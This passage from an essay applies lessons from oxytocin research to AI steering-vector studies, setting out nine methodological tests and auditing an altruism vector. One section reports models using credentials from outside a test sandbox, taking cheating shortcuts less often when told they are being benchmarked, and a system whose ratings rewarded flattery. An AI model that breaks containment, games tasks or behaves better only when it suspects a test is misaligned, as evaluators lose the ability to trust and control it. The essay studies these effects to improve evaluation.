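If a researcher has 1,000 answers to 10 prompts, collecting ten times as many answers to the same prompts adds almost no information, while spreading the 1,000 answers over 100 prompts makes them about eight times as informative. The prompts also need to be a fair sample of the situations the researcher cares about, because even a thousand versions of the dictator game cover only that game.

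Running each prompt with and without the vector doesn't remove this problem. It cancels differences between prompts in how generous the model is without steering, but not differences in how steering changes its answers. In Braun's experiments, steering shifted the model's preference the wrong way on about a third of the questions, so those differences can be large.

Mikolajczak's laboratory made the equivalent mistake with people by treating each man's repeated decisions as independent. In their study of side effects, Ong and colleagues avoided this mistake by calculating uncertainty from their 96 prompts rather than from the 1,920 answers they collected for each behaviour they steered.

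All 1,000 answers in the example also come from one model, which makes them more like 1,000 decisions by one person than a survey of 1,000 people. That limitation is acceptable for a developer who only wants to steer that model, but a claim about language models in general requires testing several, preferably from different developers.

### When the model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Anthropic tested its new model in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and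 Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal states during automated audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the evidence linked the model's recognition of a test to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) quotes these results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much recognising a test changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

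*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives one estimate from a small experiment. peralice placed Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it to cheat, then added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. The share of runs in which the model took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the share only from 57% to 53%. peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days, reports this comparison for one environment, and calls the work very tentative.

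If the result holds up, tests could make such models look better than they are. Language models are trained on a lot of economics, so they would probably recognize a request to divide $100 with an anonymous player as an experiment. The investors in Zurich, all men, also knew they were in an experiment, whether they received oxytocin or placebo. The steered and unsteered versions of a model likewise see the same prompt, but comparing them could still mislead if the vector changes how strongly the model suspects a test, or works only when the model thinks it is in one.

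Researchers could check both possibilities by running each task with and without the vector, and in each case with and without a line identifying the task as a test. They should also include tasks that don't look like games, such as deciding how much of a shared computing budget to leave for other users. The small, older models in most steering studies may detect little, but the change between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 suggests that researchers can't assume the same of the next model.

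### Nine tests taken from the oxytocin record

Each of these tests addresses something that went wrong, or that researchers learned too late, in the research on oxytocin.

1. Preregister the outcomes. The main result from Zurich passed the usual threshold only on a one-sided test, and in Mikolajczak's laboratory only one of 25 tasks showed a significant overall effect. Steering researchers should record the games, the wording, the analysis and the rule for choosing layers and strengths before they run the final tests, then report every result.
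2. Use placebo vectors. The largest reported effect of oxytocin on trust disappeared in repeats where the experimenters no longer knew who had taken the hormone. In steering, the basic placebo is a random direction of the same length, added at the same layer. Random directions often do very little, so a stricter placebo is a vector built in the same way from an unrelated contrast, such as formal and casual prompts.
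3. Include a non-social control with the same odds. Kosfeld and colleagues designed a good one but did not report a test of whether oxytocin's effect was larger with a human partner. A steered model should invest with a person and with a random device that has the same record, and researchers should test the difference between the two effects directly.
4. Measure actions as well as words, in every role the name implies. Oxytocin became a "moral molecule" even though trustees who took it returned no more money. A model steered towards trust or generosity should also play the trustee, who can keep everything. Ratings of its tone are not enough, since the forgiveness vector made Qwen sound more forgiving while it sent less money.
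5. Test unseen settings and models. An experiment on male students in Zurich became a claim about humans. Researchers should keep some games, wordings, languages and at least one family of models out of the development process, and use them only once the method is final.
6. State the smallest effect of interest. Many early replications were too small to show that an effect was absent. A steering study should specify in advance how large a benefit is worth having and how large a side effect is acceptable. Even Ong and colleagues' design, with about 128,000 answers per model, could miss side effects smaller than 0.10 to 0.12 points on a four-point scale.
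7. Name moderators in advance. The 2020 replication included 17 tests of moderators and subgroups, and the result for distrustful men became convincing only after a preregistered experiment on new participants. Someone who expects a vector to work less well when the model reasons at length should predict this, then test it on new prompts.
8. Measure a full panel of side effects. Four years after the Zurich experiment, another team reported that oxytocin also increased envy and gloating. For a generosity vector, the panel should cover honesty, flattery, refusals, ordinary ability and how easily others can exploit the model.
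9. Compare the vector with a plain prompt. In pilot sessions for the 2020 replication, men who introduced themselves and shook hands sent about as much, on average, as the oxytocin group in Zurich. The sessions were small, but a handshake may achieve as much as the spray was supposed to. The equivalent in steering is to ask the model to be generous, and to compare both the benefits and the side effects.

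Declerck and her co-authors recommended some of these practices for hormone research, including preregistration and calculating the sample size beforehand. They also asked for better theory, because many papers gave only "fuzzy reasons" for the effects they reported. Steering researchers could do this by naming, before they run any experiments, a situation in which they expect their vector to have no effect.

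### An audit of the altruism vector

The study by Zhang and colleagues is fair to audit because it is recent and careful, with more controls than its main result needed. They set out to find features that cause altruistic choices, and did not claim to have given a model good values.

| Test | What Zhang and colleagues did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Preregistered outcomes | Mention no preregistration, but required features to behave consistently across nine pairs of prompts | Not met |
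| Placebo vectors | Compared features with a random set when overwriting them, but not when steering | Partly met |
| Non-social control | Used three puzzles, a lottery and a savings decision, but no random device with the trust game's odds | Partly met |
| Actions and roles | Measured amounts of money, but the model played only the investor in the trust game | Partly met |
| Unseen settings and models | Used several new games, but only one model | Partly met |
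| Smallest effect of interest | Set none | Not met |
| Moderators named in advance | Named none | Not met |
| Side-effect panel | Checked the puzzles, lottery and savings decision, but not honesty, flattery or refusals | Not met |
| Plain prompt | Measured a "generous" prompt in the dictator game, but not in the others | Partly met |

The placebo they did use was demanding because they drew its random features from candidates that already differed between the generous and selfish prompts. Overwriting this set changed giving by only 0.6 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for an equally large set of features associated with step-by-step reasoning. Given this result, a random steering vector would be unlikely to raise investment by 27 points, but they could have tested one.

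Zhang and colleagues did not define how large a change must be to count. This matters little for an effect that large, but more for the puzzles, where they call the changes negligible.

The evidence for transfer to other games is weaker than the size of the effect suggests, because each game had only one wording. With the correlation of 0.3 used above, even an unlimited number of answers to one prompt would give only about as much information as three independent answers.

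A different doubt comes from their ultimatum game, where positive steering raised the smallest offer the model said it would accept as responder. Someone who cared only about the other player's welfare would accept any offer, because rejecting it costs the other player money. The higher minimum fits a concern for fairness, or a simple pull towards "half", better than it fits altruism.

The audit doesn't overturn the central finding that, in this model and with these prompts, the vector greatly increases how much money the model hands over. But the evidence doesn't yet justify the vector's name. The most useful additional tests would be a trust game against a random device, a round in which the model is the trustee, and about a hundred new wordings of each game. All three need only the same small model and some new prompts.

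### Would these standards slow useful work?

An engineer could reasonably object that developers don't need to pass nine tests to improve a product. Unlike a dose of a drug, a vector can be switched off immediately if it causes trouble. Models also change every few months, so a model might be replaced before a long programme of tests on it was finished. And if a vector makes a deployed model less harmful on average, delaying its use allows harm that it would have prevented.

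These are good reasons to match the tests to the claim. A game designer who wants a more generous shopkeeper needs to know that the vector works in the game and doesn't ruin the dialogue. A company that says it has made its assistant more caring is making a claim about millions of conversations it hasn't seen, so it needs most of the tests on the list. Exploratory work doesn't need preregistration if researchers label it as exploratory and retest the best ideas on new prompts.

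The tests are also much easier to run on models than on people. Declerck and colleagues had to recruit 677 men in two countries, and they warn other researchers how much work a sufficiently large hormone experiment takes. A placebo vector requires only another run of the same code. Once a team has built a panel of side effects, it can run most of the panel automatically on each new model, which also addresses much of the concern about models being replaced.

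People still have to check the automatic scoring, since human raters disagreed with Ong and colleagues' scoring model on most of the behaviours they checked. Outside researchers can't steer a closed model unless its developer gives them access. Being able to switch a vector off helps only if someone notices the problem, which is hard when users like the side effect, as OpenAI found when its thumbs-up ratings rewarded flattery.
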